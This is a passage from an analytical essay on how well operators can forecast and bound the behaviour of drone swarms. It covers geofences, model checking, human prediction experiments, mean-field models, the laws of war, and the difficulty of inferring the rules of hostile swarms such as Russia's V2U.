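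People also disagree about whether the drones stayed within the bound. In Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, the organisers say that, to their knowledge, no drone landed outside the planned exclusion zone. A harbour worker says the drones looked well outside their flying zones and that one fell within metres of people he was with. Both could be right, because an exclusion zone extends beyond the area where drones are meant to fly. If so, there were people inside the exclusion zone, and a limit on where drones can fall protects people only if somebody keeps them out of that area.

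In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Cockerill, 2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts use the Sydney failure to argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and give far less attention to what an aircraft does after one. For a swarm, this means engineers should work out the bound for drones that have already lost their radio link or the power to hold position.

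### Giving the swarm fewer things to do

A fence limits where a swarm can go. Engineers can also limit what it does by choosing rules under which it settles into one of a few patterns. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues propose that people should manage swarms through these patterns. They treat each pattern as an attractor, a state the swarm returns to after a small disturbance. Every attractor has a basin, the set of starting conditions that lead to it.

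Their simulated robots fly at constant speed, can only turn at a limited rate, and have zones of repulsion, orientation and attraction like those in Couzin's model. Each robot detects a given neighbour only some of the time, and less often the farther away it is, much as a noisy sensor would. The robots settle into either a flock or a torus, a ring in which they circle a common centre. The operator can adjust a pattern without disrupting it, or push the swarm hard enough to switch it to the other. Since both patterns are stable, the operator can leave one swarm alone while dealing with another.

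The ring is particularly useful for bounding. An operator who is unsure what to do next can switch the swarm to a ring and expect it to keep circling roughly the same place, whereas a flock is not confined to one area.

How quickly the operator can switch depends on what Brown and colleagues call span and persistence. Span is the number of robots the operator influences, and persistence is how long the influence lasts. An operator who influences every robot can change the group quickly, but changing it by influencing only one robot may take a long time or be impossible.

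A modified version of the earlier example with twelve drones shows the trade-off. The drones are flying north when the operator turns $m$ of them east and holds them there. The others now average over the whole flock instead of copying only the leaders, and each closes a tenth of the gap between its velocity and that average every second. After $t$ seconds, the share of the turn still to be made is

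$$\left(1-0.1\times\frac{m}{12}\right)^t$$

With six leaders, the followers complete nine tenths of the turn in 45 seconds. With two leaders they take 137 seconds, and with one they take 275. If the operator releases two leaders after 30 seconds, so that they start averaging like the rest, the flock ends up flying north-east, only halfway through the turn.

This slowness also protects the flock, because a single drone with a broken compass has as little effect on its direction as a single drone under the operator's influence. But an emergency stop sent through two leaders would take far too long, so it has to reach every drone directly. Designers can use a small span for everyday steering and a full span for stopping.

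Attractors provide a weaker guarantee than fences. The patterns are only locally stable, so a large enough disturbance can push the swarm from one to the other without an order from the operator. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence supports the claim that people can manage swarms through attractors but doesn't prove it. They collect evidence for three consequences of the claim, which are that stable patterns exist, that people can recognise them and that people can switch the swarm between them.

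### Checking every possibility

Engineers can establish some bounds before a swarm flies. In model checking, a program checks every state that a simplified model of the swarm can reach. It either confirms that a required property always holds or produces a counterexample.

In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) applied this method to Alpha, a swarm algorithm meant to keep robots within radio range of each other. A robot normally moves straight ahead. If it loses contact with another robot and has too few contacts left, it turns round, and when it regains contact it turns in a random direction. The program checked whether all the robots would always end up connected, and found a counterexample that a hundred simulated runs could easily have missed. In it, three robots on a 5-by-5 grid all end up moving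 south for ever, and one of them never rejoins the others.

The difficulty is the number of states, which grows so quickly as robots are added that computer scientists call the problem state explosion. On an 8-by-8 grid, a robot can be in 64 cells, face 4 directions and be in one of 2 states of motion, which gives 512 combinations. Three robots have $512^3$, or about 134 million, and recording whose turn it is to move triples that to about 403 million. Each extra robot multiplies the total by at least 512, so the total for 100 robots has more than 270 digits.

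Symmetry makes the problem smaller. If the whole swarm shifts or rotates together, the robots' positions and headings relative to each other stay the same, so only one of the arrangements needs checking. Antuña and colleagues fixed one robot's position and heading and described the others relative to it, which reduced the number of states from 403 million to 3.1 million. The time to check three robots on a 6-by-6 grid fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes, and the largest grid they could check with three robots grew from 8-by-8 to 16-by-16. But if each cell were 10 metres across, the larger grid would cover a square only 160 metres on a side, much less than the area inside the 200-metre fence. Their computer had 4 gigabytes of memory, and a thousand times as much might allow only one more robot if the memory required grows as fast as the number of states.

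They also mention a method that scales better than theirs with the number of robots but worse with the size of the grid. It finds a cut-off, a number of robots whose behaviour represents swarms of any size.

A guarantee from model checking applies only to the model, which may leave out something important. When Antuña and colleagues rebuilt the Alpha model with explicit collision avoidance, some of the results changed. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) object that most such models leave out the robots' continuous motion, which can produce unexpected group behaviour. They note that an earlier method, which calculated probabilities using a model close to the robots' real controllers, was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

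Their alternative is reachability analysis, which encloses all the states a system could be in during each short interval of time. Suppose a drone starts within 3 metres of a known point and flies towards a village at between 9 and 11 metres per second. After 10 seconds, it is between 87 and 113 metres from that point, so it cannot have crossed a village boundary 120 metres away, but the analysis can't rule out its having crossed one 110 metres away. For more complicated systems, the program makes the enclosing region slightly too large, because the exact problem is undecidable in general. This errs on the side of safety but causes false alarms. Schupp and colleagues tried the method on robots that synchronise flashing lights, a task with only one clock per robot, which is far simpler than flight.

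Sampling can handle larger swarms, such as the ten drones in Abioye and colleagues' parcel-delivery forecast, but it gives an estimated probability rather than a guarantee.

Fences largely avoid state explosion, which is a strong reason to prefer them. If no single drone can leave the area, the swarm can't either, so engineers can check one drone's fence at a time. They can't do this for collisions or lost contact, which depend on several drones at once.

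Engineers can collect evidence for these group properties even when they cannot prove them. *AEROS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a six-stage process for doing so, from defining what the swarm must do safely to deploying it. They note that existing robot safety standards cover individual machines but not hazards that emerge from a group. Their example is a swarm that fetches coats in a public cloakroom. Each robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. In 1,000 seconds of normal operation, the swarm as a whole must come within 2 metres of people fewer than ten times. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of such encounters must rise by less than 10 per cent.

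Together, these limits describe much of what a worried guest would want to know, although none specifies where any robot will be. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues tested nearly all of them in a simulated laboratory 4 metres square. These checks help to show that the requirements are sensible, but they fall far short of guaranteeing that a swarm will meet them at an event with thousands of guests.

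### What the law asks

The laws of war mostly regulate a weapon's effects and do not require a commander to know its path. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the states that have joined it, prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Attackers must also weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage. A commander could meet these duties without knowing where each drone will be, but would need to know what the drones might hit.

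US policy comes closer to requiring a bound. Under the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must stop or seek further input from the operator. The directive doesn't bind other countries, and the department can rewrite it.

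In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the area, duration and scale of use. In a 2020 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel distinguished two kinds of predictability: whether a system performs as it did in tests, and whether people can anticipate its individual actions. A swarm kept within set limits could perform as it did in tests even if its individual actions were hard to anticipate. Under the ICRC's wording, such a swarm might be acceptable if its effects remained predictable.

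International talks have not yet turned these proposals into binding rules. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons produced a non-binding text on 5 September 2026 (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The group concluded that compliance with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, and a meeting in Geneva in November is due to consider its recommendations (Tom's Hardware, *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*).

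### What is inside the fence

Critics of bounding argue that a fence does not determine which target inside it the drones will strike. Amir describes a good example, a January 2026 demonstration on a test range that involved one drone, not a swarm. According to the headline, the strike relied on a human-drawn map, but the article does not mention the map again. Tom's Hardware adds that the drone flew under human-set parameters to attack an armoured engineering vehicle. It searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the possible targets, and completed the mission in under 320 seconds without needing a radio link.

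If the drone flew at about 20 metres per second, as one did in another of the developer's tests, it could have travelled 6.4 kilometres in that time. The area within that distance is about 129 square kilometres, so without a fence, the bound on a long mission is too large to be of much use. But even a perfect fence around the test range would not have let the pilot predict which vehicle the drone would rank first.

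A fatal attack in Ukraine illustrates the objection better. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, the Russian operators directed a single drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose a target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three people. The operators' fairly precise choice of location did not protect the people there.

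The value of a fence therefore depends on what it encloses. The 200-metre fence would contain about one person in countryside with 10 people per square kilometre, and more than 600 in a town with 5,000 per square kilometre. An operator can reduce the danger by also limiting the type of target, the number of strikes and the time allowed, but a limit on target type is only as reliable as the software that recognises the target.

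Suppose 50 civilian vehicles are spread evenly over the area a drone can reach in 30 seconds, and the software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a military target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 39 per cent. A 200-metre fence would leave about six vehicles inside and cut that chance to 6 per cent. The fence makes an attack on the wrong vehicle much less likely without improving the software, but the 6 per cent figure is still a forecast of what the swarm might do rather than a bound on it.

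### Room to adapt

A second objection is that tight bounds remove the adaptability that people want from swarms. If twelve drones are searching a wood for a missing person and the person walks out of the area the drones are confined to, they can't follow. A swarm limited to two patterns, a flock and a ring, can't develop a third when the terrain requires one.

However, this objection treats different kinds of adaptability as one. If two of the twelve drones fail, the other ten can spread out to cover the gaps without leaving the fence. A bound can even require a swarm to adapt. In the cloakroom, every robot outside the delivery area has to move at least once every 100 seconds, so a swarm that kept everyone safe by standing still would violate the bound. A fence does prevent pursuit, but near a village the operator may want that.

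Fencing in a swarm can also make its position inside the fence harder to forecast. Drones that turn back at the edge fly towards those behind them, so crowding there can create the close encounters in which small errors grow quickly.

An operator who needs the swarm to pursue a target could move the fence with the swarm. But a swarm flying at 15 metres per second from the centre of a 200-metre fence takes only about 11 seconds to reach the point where the autopilots begin to brake. The operator needs 8 of those seconds to notice the movement and send a new boundary to all the drones. To avoid stopping the swarm every few seconds, the operator has to place the next fence where the swarm is about to go, which still requires a forecast.

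## What must be projected: each drone, the whole group or the mission's result?

To keep a fence around a moving swarm, an operator has to know roughly where the swarm's outline will be in about ten seconds, but not which drone will be at the front. The two explanations for poor prediction, chaotic swarm dynamics and human limits, conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different forecasts. The evidence for chaos comes mainly from calculations of how fast errors grow in the positions and velocities of individual members over long simulations, whereas the experiments that show human limits had people watch a whole group, often for half a minute or less.

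Both views can be right about the same flock. In Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's steadiest flock, chaos would ruin a forecast of which drone will be leading ten minutes from now, but not one of how far the flock's centre will advance in the next 18 seconds.

### Drawing the outline in advance

Walker tested directly how well people can project a swarm's outline. He showed 26 people 256 simulated robots on a touch screen for 30 seconds at a time and asked them to draw the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. The robots started with random positions and headings in a square 24 metres wide, moved at up to 1 metre per second, and performed rendezvous, flocking or dispersion. Participants could redraw the outline as often as they liked. Each participant saw every combination of the three behaviours and four displays twice, for a total of 24 trials.

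To score a prediction, Walker drew the tightest convex outline, the shape a stretched rubber band would take, around the participant's drawing and another around the robots' final positions. The overlap score is

$$A=\frac{|H_u\cap H_r|}{|H_u\cup H_r|}$$

where $H_u$ is the area the participant drew and $H_r$ is the area the robots ended up in. The numerator is the area the two share, and the denominator is the area they cover together. The score is 100 per cent for a perfect prediction and zero if the outlines don't touch. It falls if the drawing is in the wrong place, too large or too small.

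These percentages are hard to picture, but two equal circles can help. If their radius is $r$ and their centres are $d$ apart, they share an area of

$$2r^2\arccos\frac{d}{2r}-\frac{d}{2}\sqrt{4r^2-d^2}$$

The table shows how far out of place a circle of the right size would have to be to get each average score, according to this formula.

| Behaviour | Score, all predictions | Equivalent misplacement | Score, first 15 seconds | Equivalent misplacement |
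|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 65.8% | 0.33 radii | 63.1% | 0.36 radii |
| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 0.64 radii | 34.4% | 0.79 radii |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 0.69 radii | 25.4% | 0.97 radii |

Early predictions for a flock were therefore typically as bad as a circle misplaced by almost its whole radius, which would miss about 60 per cent of the ground where the flock ended up. If the flock was 20 metres across and flew 25 metres, a heading error of about 22 degrees would misplace the circle by 9.7 metres, or 0.97 radii. But we can't tell the kind of mistake from the score, because a circle with the right centre and a radius 58 per cent too large would also score 40 per cent.

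The averages for all predictions combine guesses made at the start of a trial with guesses made just before the end. Judging by the degrees of freedom in Walker's tests, there were about 1,654 predictions, about 723 of them in the first half of a trial. If the proportion was the same for flocking, the later flocking predictions averaged about 51 per cent, twice the early average. The operator near the village needs 18 seconds' warning, so the early scores are the better guide.

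### Easy in proportion, hard in metres

Walker had expected rendezvous to be the easiest behaviour to predict, because it was the easiest to recognise in his earlier study, but scores for dispersion were much higher. He suggests that this is partly because people can't draw precisely with a finger. A slip of a given size lowers the score more on a small outline, and swarms end up smaller when they gather than when they disperse. For example, drawing a perfect circle 1 metre to one side gives a score of 94 per cent for a group with a radius of 20 metres but only 77 per cent for one with a radius of 5 metres.

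The ranking could even reverse if Walker measured errors in metres. If the gathered swarm has a radius of 5 metres and the dispersed one a radius of 30, the average misplacements in the table come to about 3 metres for rendezvous and 10 for dispersion. An operator keeping drones out of a village needs to know their distance from the boundary in metres, and might find the gathering swarm much easier to manage despite its lower score.

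### Thirty-four numbers instead of 768

The four displays differed greatly in how much data the swarm would have to send.

| Display | What participants saw | Numbers per update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Every robot's position and heading | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre and ellipses | The swarm's midpoint, an ellipse around the swarm and a smaller one around its middle half | 34 | 51.2% |
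| Leaders on the edge | Up to eight robots that define the smallest enclosing ellipse | 16 | 45.5% |
| Leaders throughout the swarm | A changing set of robots, with nearly all others in range of one | Varies | 46.9% |

People predicted the swarm's outline as well from a centre and two ellipses as from all 256 robots, and did worse with either leader display. A conference paper, *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), had reported the same result. We would expect this if people see a crowd as one thing. The result depends on what people are asked to predict, since the ellipses would not help someone who had to say where a particular robot would be.

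The advantage was less consistent for early predictions. When Walker pooled the three behaviours, the four displays did not differ significantly in the first 15 seconds. For rendezvous, the ellipses still beat the leaders spread throughout the swarm, by 37.5 to 31.7 per cent, and for dispersion, full information beat both leader displays by about 5 points. Most participants preferred full information, although it didn't improve their predictions overall.

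Walker had expected showing the leaders to help most with flocks, because the ellipses don't show headings, but he reports no such advantage. In his flocking rule, leaders throughout the swarm receive the commanded heading and the other robots copy them. Highlighting the leaders would have revealed the answer in the earlier example of twelve drones, where the leaders never changed. But Walker's robots took turns leading, switching roughly every ten seconds, which may have made the leaders hard to follow.

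### How much of the error could people have avoided?

Walker's tests appear to treat the 1,654 predictions as independent, although they came from only 26 people. A participant who redraws an outline three times in one trial makes three related guesses at the same answer, and counting them separately can make a result look more certain than it is. The gap of more than 20 points between dispersion and the other behaviours would probably survive a stricter analysis, but the gap of about 5 points between displays might not.

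Walker doesn't compare his participants with any computed forecast, which is a more serious gap for the argument about human limits. The score of 25.4 per cent shows that people were wrong, but not whether anyone could have done better with the same information.

A few simple comparisons would have helped. One is to assume the flock's outline stays where it is. If a flock kept the outline of its 24-metre starting square and flew 25 metres in a straight line, this forecast would score between zero and about 4 per cent, depending on the direction. Even the participants' early predictions did much better than that on average. Another is to extend each robot's present motion, but at the start of a trial this would send the robots off in all directions, because their headings were random. The most informative comparison would be a forward simulation using the commanded heading and the flocking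 rule. It should start from positions with realistic errors, because a program that reruns a simulation from its true state would get almost everything right without showing what is possible with real drones.

Such a simulation might have done well. At the start, a robot in the middle of the square had about 35 others within its 5-metre range, and in Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's model, errors grew much more slowly when members responded to more neighbours. Walker's rules are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but chaos seems unlikely to have ruined a forecast of his swarm within 30 seconds.

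Walker could also have measured the drawing error separately. In his next experiment, he paused a flock and asked 21 people to draw its present outline, which requires no projection. If the same people had drawn both present and future outlines for all three behaviours, he could have compared their scores to find how much less accurate they were when predicting.

### Why a group can be easier to forecast than its members

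The centre of a swarm is an average, so errors in the forecasts of individual drones partly cancel out. If each drone's forecast has a typical error of $\sigma$ in a given direction, and the errors of any two drones have a correlation of $c$, the typical error for the centre of $N$ drones is

$$\sigma_{\text{centre}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}$$

If 100 drones have individual errors of 10 metres and those errors are uncorrelated, the error for the centre is only 1 metre. But a gust of wind pushes all the drones the same way, which correlates their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, the error for the centre is 4.6 metres, and even an infinitely large swarm would only reduce it to 4.5. Flocking can also create correlation, because a drone that turns the wrong way makes its neighbours turn too.

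Averaging doesn't make the edge of the swarm easier to predict. If each of 100 drones independently has a 1 per cent chance of straying more than 30 metres from its forecast position, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. An operator can therefore have an excellent forecast of the swarm's centre but a poor one of whether any drone will enter the village. This is a good reason to ask for a forecast of the swarm's outline and to leave a margin outside it.

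Engineers take averaging further with mean-field models, which replace the individual robots with the expected number, or density, of robots in each place. *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms* (2022) describes models of this kind in which robots move at random between a limited number of locations and reproduce the planned movement of the group "in expectation". For example, suppose 100 robots start in area A. Every minute, each robot in A has a 10 per cent chance of moving to area B, and each robot in B has a 5 per cent chance of moving back. The expected share in B after $t$ minutes is

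$$x_t=\tfrac23\left(1-0.85^t\right)$$

This forecasts about 54 robots in B after ten minutes. Nobody can say which robots they will be, but if the robots move independently, the number will usually be within about 5 of the forecast.

The forecast is much less useful for small groups. With 10 robots, it predicts 5.4 in area B with a typical error of 1.6, almost a third of the forecast. With 10,000 robots, it predicts about 5,350 there with a typical error of 50, less than 1 per cent of the forecast. *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics* (2025) describes the same trend in a more complicated model, in which robots spread over patches of ground to match a desired map. The random swarm gets closer to the mean-field prediction as the number of robots increases.

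Ukrainian groups of three to eight drones are far from that limit, although the method can work for small groups. In *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021), simulated robots collected objects and carried them to a nest. A model based on mean-field theory closely predicted how many robots would be returning to the nest and how many would be avoiding each other, even in swarms of 50 or fewer. The fit was worst when the objects were scattered at random, the least linear of the four arrangements, and the paper cautions that success with small swarms may depend on the control algorithm. An operator could use such a forecast to estimate how many robots will be free for another task, but not to predict where a particular robot will go.

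### When the average misleads

A density map alone is not enough to predict where a flock will go. Two flocks with the same density map, one flying north and the other east at 10 metres per second, would be about 255 metres apart after 18 seconds. *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms* (2026) compares three models for robots that gather into clumps. One records how many robots point in each direction at each place, another keeps only the density and the average heading, and the simplest keeps only the density. The density-only model works if the robots' common heading fades quickly compared with changes in density. In a travelling flock the heading persists, so the model has to include it.

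A choice between two routes causes a different problem. Suppose drones approaching a hill can pass on the left or right. About once a second, each drone picks three drones at random and adopts the choice that most of them have made. If $x$ is the share choosing left, the mean-field equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

When exactly half the drones choose left, $x$ doesn't change, so the equation predicts that half the swarm will pass on each side, but this balance is unstable. If each of 100 drones makes its first choice by tossing a coin, the share choosing left will typically differ from half by about 5 percentage points. A swarm that starts with 55 per cent choosing left will reach 75 per cent after about 3.5 seconds, and soon almost all the drones will go left.

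Using more drones only postpones this. With 10,000 drones, the typical imbalance is half a percentage point, and the same majority takes about 8 seconds to form. As in the horizon formula, a much smaller starting error adds only a little time. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) warns that random fluctuations in finite swarms can significantly alter their behaviour, so engineers should check whether predictions for an infinite swarm still hold. In the hill example, they do not hold near an even split, but the forecast becomes easy once a clear majority has formed.

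If the swarm splits, summaries can mislead even when every number in them is correct. Suppose it forms two round groups, each 20 metres across, with their centres 60 metres apart. The swarm's centre lies in the empty ground between them. A single convex outline around both groups covers about 1,500 square metres, and almost 60 per cent of it is empty. Walker's overlap score has the same weakness. If a participant correctly drew two separate groups, the scoring would join them into one outline, so it could not distinguish this drawing from a prediction of one long group.

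### Stopping the clock to ask

Drawing an outline is one way to measure projection, but the standard method is to freeze a simulation and question the operator, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working with a single robot, researchers whited out the headset display and stopped both the participant and the robot. The participant then answered six questions from memory, covering perception, comprehension and projection for both the robot and its surroundings.

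The wording of a projection question determines what it measures. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots supervising 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones which building the fleet would finish inspecting next. They also asked how many drones were likely to stop operating automatically within the next minute. Both questions assumed that operations would continue unchanged, so a pilot's later order couldn't make a good answer look wrong.

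The pilots' average scores for predicting the next building were 0.78 with 5 drones, 0.67 with 10 and 0.72 with 15, out of a maximum of 1. Their scores for predicting stoppages fell from 0.83 to 0.75 and then 0.61. Larger fleets thus seemed to make it harder to predict what would happen to the drones, while affecting the mission forecast less. But each average comes from only 18 answers, and the pilots' scores varied widely. Signal losses also became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the pilots had more to predict. The fleet was centrally planned, so the study did not test whether pilots could predict emergent movement.

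Roundtree and colleagues compared displays by asking operators about a group's collective choice, such as whether support for a site would decrease. Participants answered 65.5 per cent of the projection questions correctly when they saw every drone and 89.9 per cent when they saw each group as a single icon. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two displays went to different participants at different universities. Participants could also answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time by guessing. Walker's participants, by contrast, predicted outlines no better with a summary, perhaps because a crowd of dots already shows its own outline.

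### Does better projection go with better results?

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring projection for a true swarm. Its 31 participants helped 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots used local communication to move towards the strongest signal, while the operator marked dangerous areas for them to avoid and could push nearby robots by swiping. The dangers appeared at random, moved or spread. The researchers paused each five-minute task twice to ask 28 questions, and participants could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. The projection questions covered all three kinds of forecast: where the robots would be, how many would be disabled or trapped, and how long the task would take. Most concerned only the next few seconds.

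Wattearachchi and colleagues measured success by the distance from the centre of the working robots to the target. People with higher projection scores tended to get the robots closer, with a correlation of −0.60 between score and distance over the three tasks. The correlation was −0.64 for perception but only −0.32 for comprehension. For projection, it was −0.63 with spreading dangers alone. This makes sense, because somebody who foresees where a fire will spread can mark the ground before the robots reach it.

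These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from the participants' second attempt, which Wattearachchi and colleagues chose partly because it produced more significant correlations. With 31 people, a correlation of −0.60 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to −0.8. Good results may also have made the questions easier, because once most robots have gathered near the target, it takes little foresight to say where they will be in a few seconds.

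Walker's experiment with a paused flock found a much weaker relationship. How accurately people drew the flock's present outline and heading explained about 5 per cent of the variation in how long they took to guide it to a goal. This doesn't contradict the result for projection, because Walker measured awareness of the present, but it shows that better awareness doesn't always bring much better control.

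Predicting the mission's result also requires a definition of success. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) report that participants brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98 per cent of tasks, but that more than half of the robots reached it in only about 67 per cent. Always forecasting success would therefore be wrong about a third of the time under the stricter definition, even though it would almost always be right under the looser one.

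Researchers could ask the operator near the village how likely it is that any drone will cross the boundary within the next 18 seconds if nobody gives another order. They could then run a copy of the simulation for 18 seconds past the pause to find the answer. This would test how well the operator can project the swarm's edge as far ahead as they need to, without asking them to draw it.

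## Are the swarm's rules and positions known in combat?

Researchers can pause a simulated swarm and then run it forward to see where it goes, because the simulator stores every robot's exact position and every rule. Nobody has such complete information in a real battle. How much of it an operator's software can reconstruct depends mostly on whether the swarm is friendly or hostile and whether its radios still work.

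### A friendly swarm with working radios

Prediction is easiest for a friendly swarm that nobody is jamming, because the control station has the drones' program and receives their reports. It lacks only information that the drones don't report, such as the next gust of wind or an obstacle that one drone has just detected.

The reports can also spread errors. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that each drone uses the positions the others send to work out its next command. In a spoofing attack, false satellite signals make a drone's receiver calculate the wrong position. If one of a drone's five neighbours reports a position 50 metres east of its real one, the average position of the five shifts 10 metres east, and the cohesion rule pulls the drone towards the wrong place. The operator's screen shows the false position too, and because the reports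 keep arriving on time, the operator sees no sign of a fault.

### When the reports stop

The circle that limits where a drone can go next also limits where a drone that has stopped reporting can be now. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and last reported 5 seconds ago, it may be up to 100 metres from its marker on the map. A 3-metre error in the last reported position and a wind of 5 metres per second raise the limit to 128 metres downwind.

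The drone's last known velocity narrows this down. If the drone cannot accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared, then after 5 seconds it is within 37.5 metres of where it would be if it had kept that velocity. This region has a seventh of the area of the 100-metre circle. But after 10 seconds the distance grows to 150 metres, and the area is more than half that of the circle based on speed alone.

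Knowing the swarm's rules can help to locate a silent drone, but only if the software also has data on which messages the drone still receives. For example, a flock flying north may turn east just as one drone falls silent. If the drone still receives the others' messages, it turns with them and is about 100 metres further east after 5 seconds. If it receives nothing and flies straight on, it is 100 metres further north. The two positions are 141 metres apart, and the software cannot determine which is right. The same problem applies to every link in the swarm. Twelve drones form 66 pairs, and a jammer may cut some of these links while leaving others intact, which changes which drones count as neighbours. Jamming therefore alters the swarm's movement as well as hiding its state.

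A silent drone may also have crashed. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) points out that when a drone is lost, a model must also remove its later influence on the others. In the earlier example of seven drones flying north and five flying east at 10 metres per second, the flock settles on a heading 36 degrees east of north. If enemy fire destroys two of the five eastbound drones, the rest settle at 23 degrees. Software that still counts the two lost drones will misplace the flock's centre by about 30 metres after 18 seconds.

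With ten silent drones, there are 1,024 possible combinations of survivors. A forward simulation can sample from these, but it needs the probability that a silent drone has been lost. That probability depends on the enemy's jammers and guns, and the owner can't look it up in the swarm's program.

Engineers can try to keep the links open. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes the Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance drone whose radio constantly scans for unjammed frequencies and lets the operator switch among six bands. Each successful switch gives the operator the drone's current position, replacing a growing circle of possible positions on the map.

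They can also give the drones something predictable to do when contact is lost. The Ukrainian system Pasika, according to The Straits Times, lets drones find their own way to a set area and orbit there until the operator assigns targets. As long as such a drone can still navigate, its owner knows roughly where it is, however long it has been out of contact. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the arms industry, argues that swarm software must handle lost communication and navigation errors on its own, because an operator can step in for one drone but not for a whole swarm. Software that forecasts a jammed swarm's movements therefore needs these fallback rules as well as the ordinary ones.

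### The V2U's attack queue

Russia's V2U attack drone is a good test of how well outsiders can know a swarm's rules. The Straits Times describes a queue in which the colour of each drone's wings determines its place. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and its followers may go with it.

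The description leaves open what jumping the queue involves. In the simplest version, the drone moves up one place. Suppose seven drones have seven targets, and the fourth drone loses sight of the third drone. The fourth then attacks the third target and the three drones behind it each move up one, so the third target gets two attackers and the seventh gets none. If each of the six lines of sight independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will break. Even someone who knew the rule couldn't forecast the attack without knowing which drones could see each other.

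It is far from certain that the V2U follows this rule. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more technical account that draws on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones. It suggests that six or seven drones fly at staggered heights to keep each other in view and recognise each other by the markings on their wings. CSIS calls this interpretation "inferential" and does not describe an attack queue. It also says that if air defences destroy one drone, the others take evasive action and then regroup, whereas under the queue rule the followers should move up and attack. Both accounts could be true at different stages of a mission, but they lead to different forecasts of where the drones will be after a loss.

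Much of the evidence comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who has inspected recovered V2Us. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) attributes the swarm claim to him. He reported that seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 before diving at their targets. Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether the V2U can swarm. CSIS appears to describe the same incident, so its account is not fully independent. Photographs confirm that the wings have different colours. The circle is weaker evidence about the rule, because drones might also circle under a flocking rule or a simple instruction to orbit.

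The V2U has also changed over time. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, while those from October and November had no modem. In February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a V2U with a mesh modem, which relays messages from drone to drone (Militarnyi, *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*). A drone with such a modem might not need to see the one ahead, so an analyst who had correctly worked out the rule in November could have been wrong by March.

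Without a modem, a V2U can't report its position to its own side either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* cites a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that the drone probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The drone flies at 60 to 100 kilometres per hour, according to *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*, so ten minutes after launch it could be as far as 10 to 17 kilometres away. The Russians may know the program and the planned route, but they couldn't tell if the drones had left that route.

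### Working out rules from tracks

Defenders who can't read a hostile swarm's program can try to infer its rules from the way it moves. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, developed a general method. They first choose a broad form for the rule. In the simplest version, each member's velocity is the average of the pulls and pushes from all the others, and these depend only on distance:

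$$\dot x_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\phi\big(\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)\,(x_j-x_i)$$

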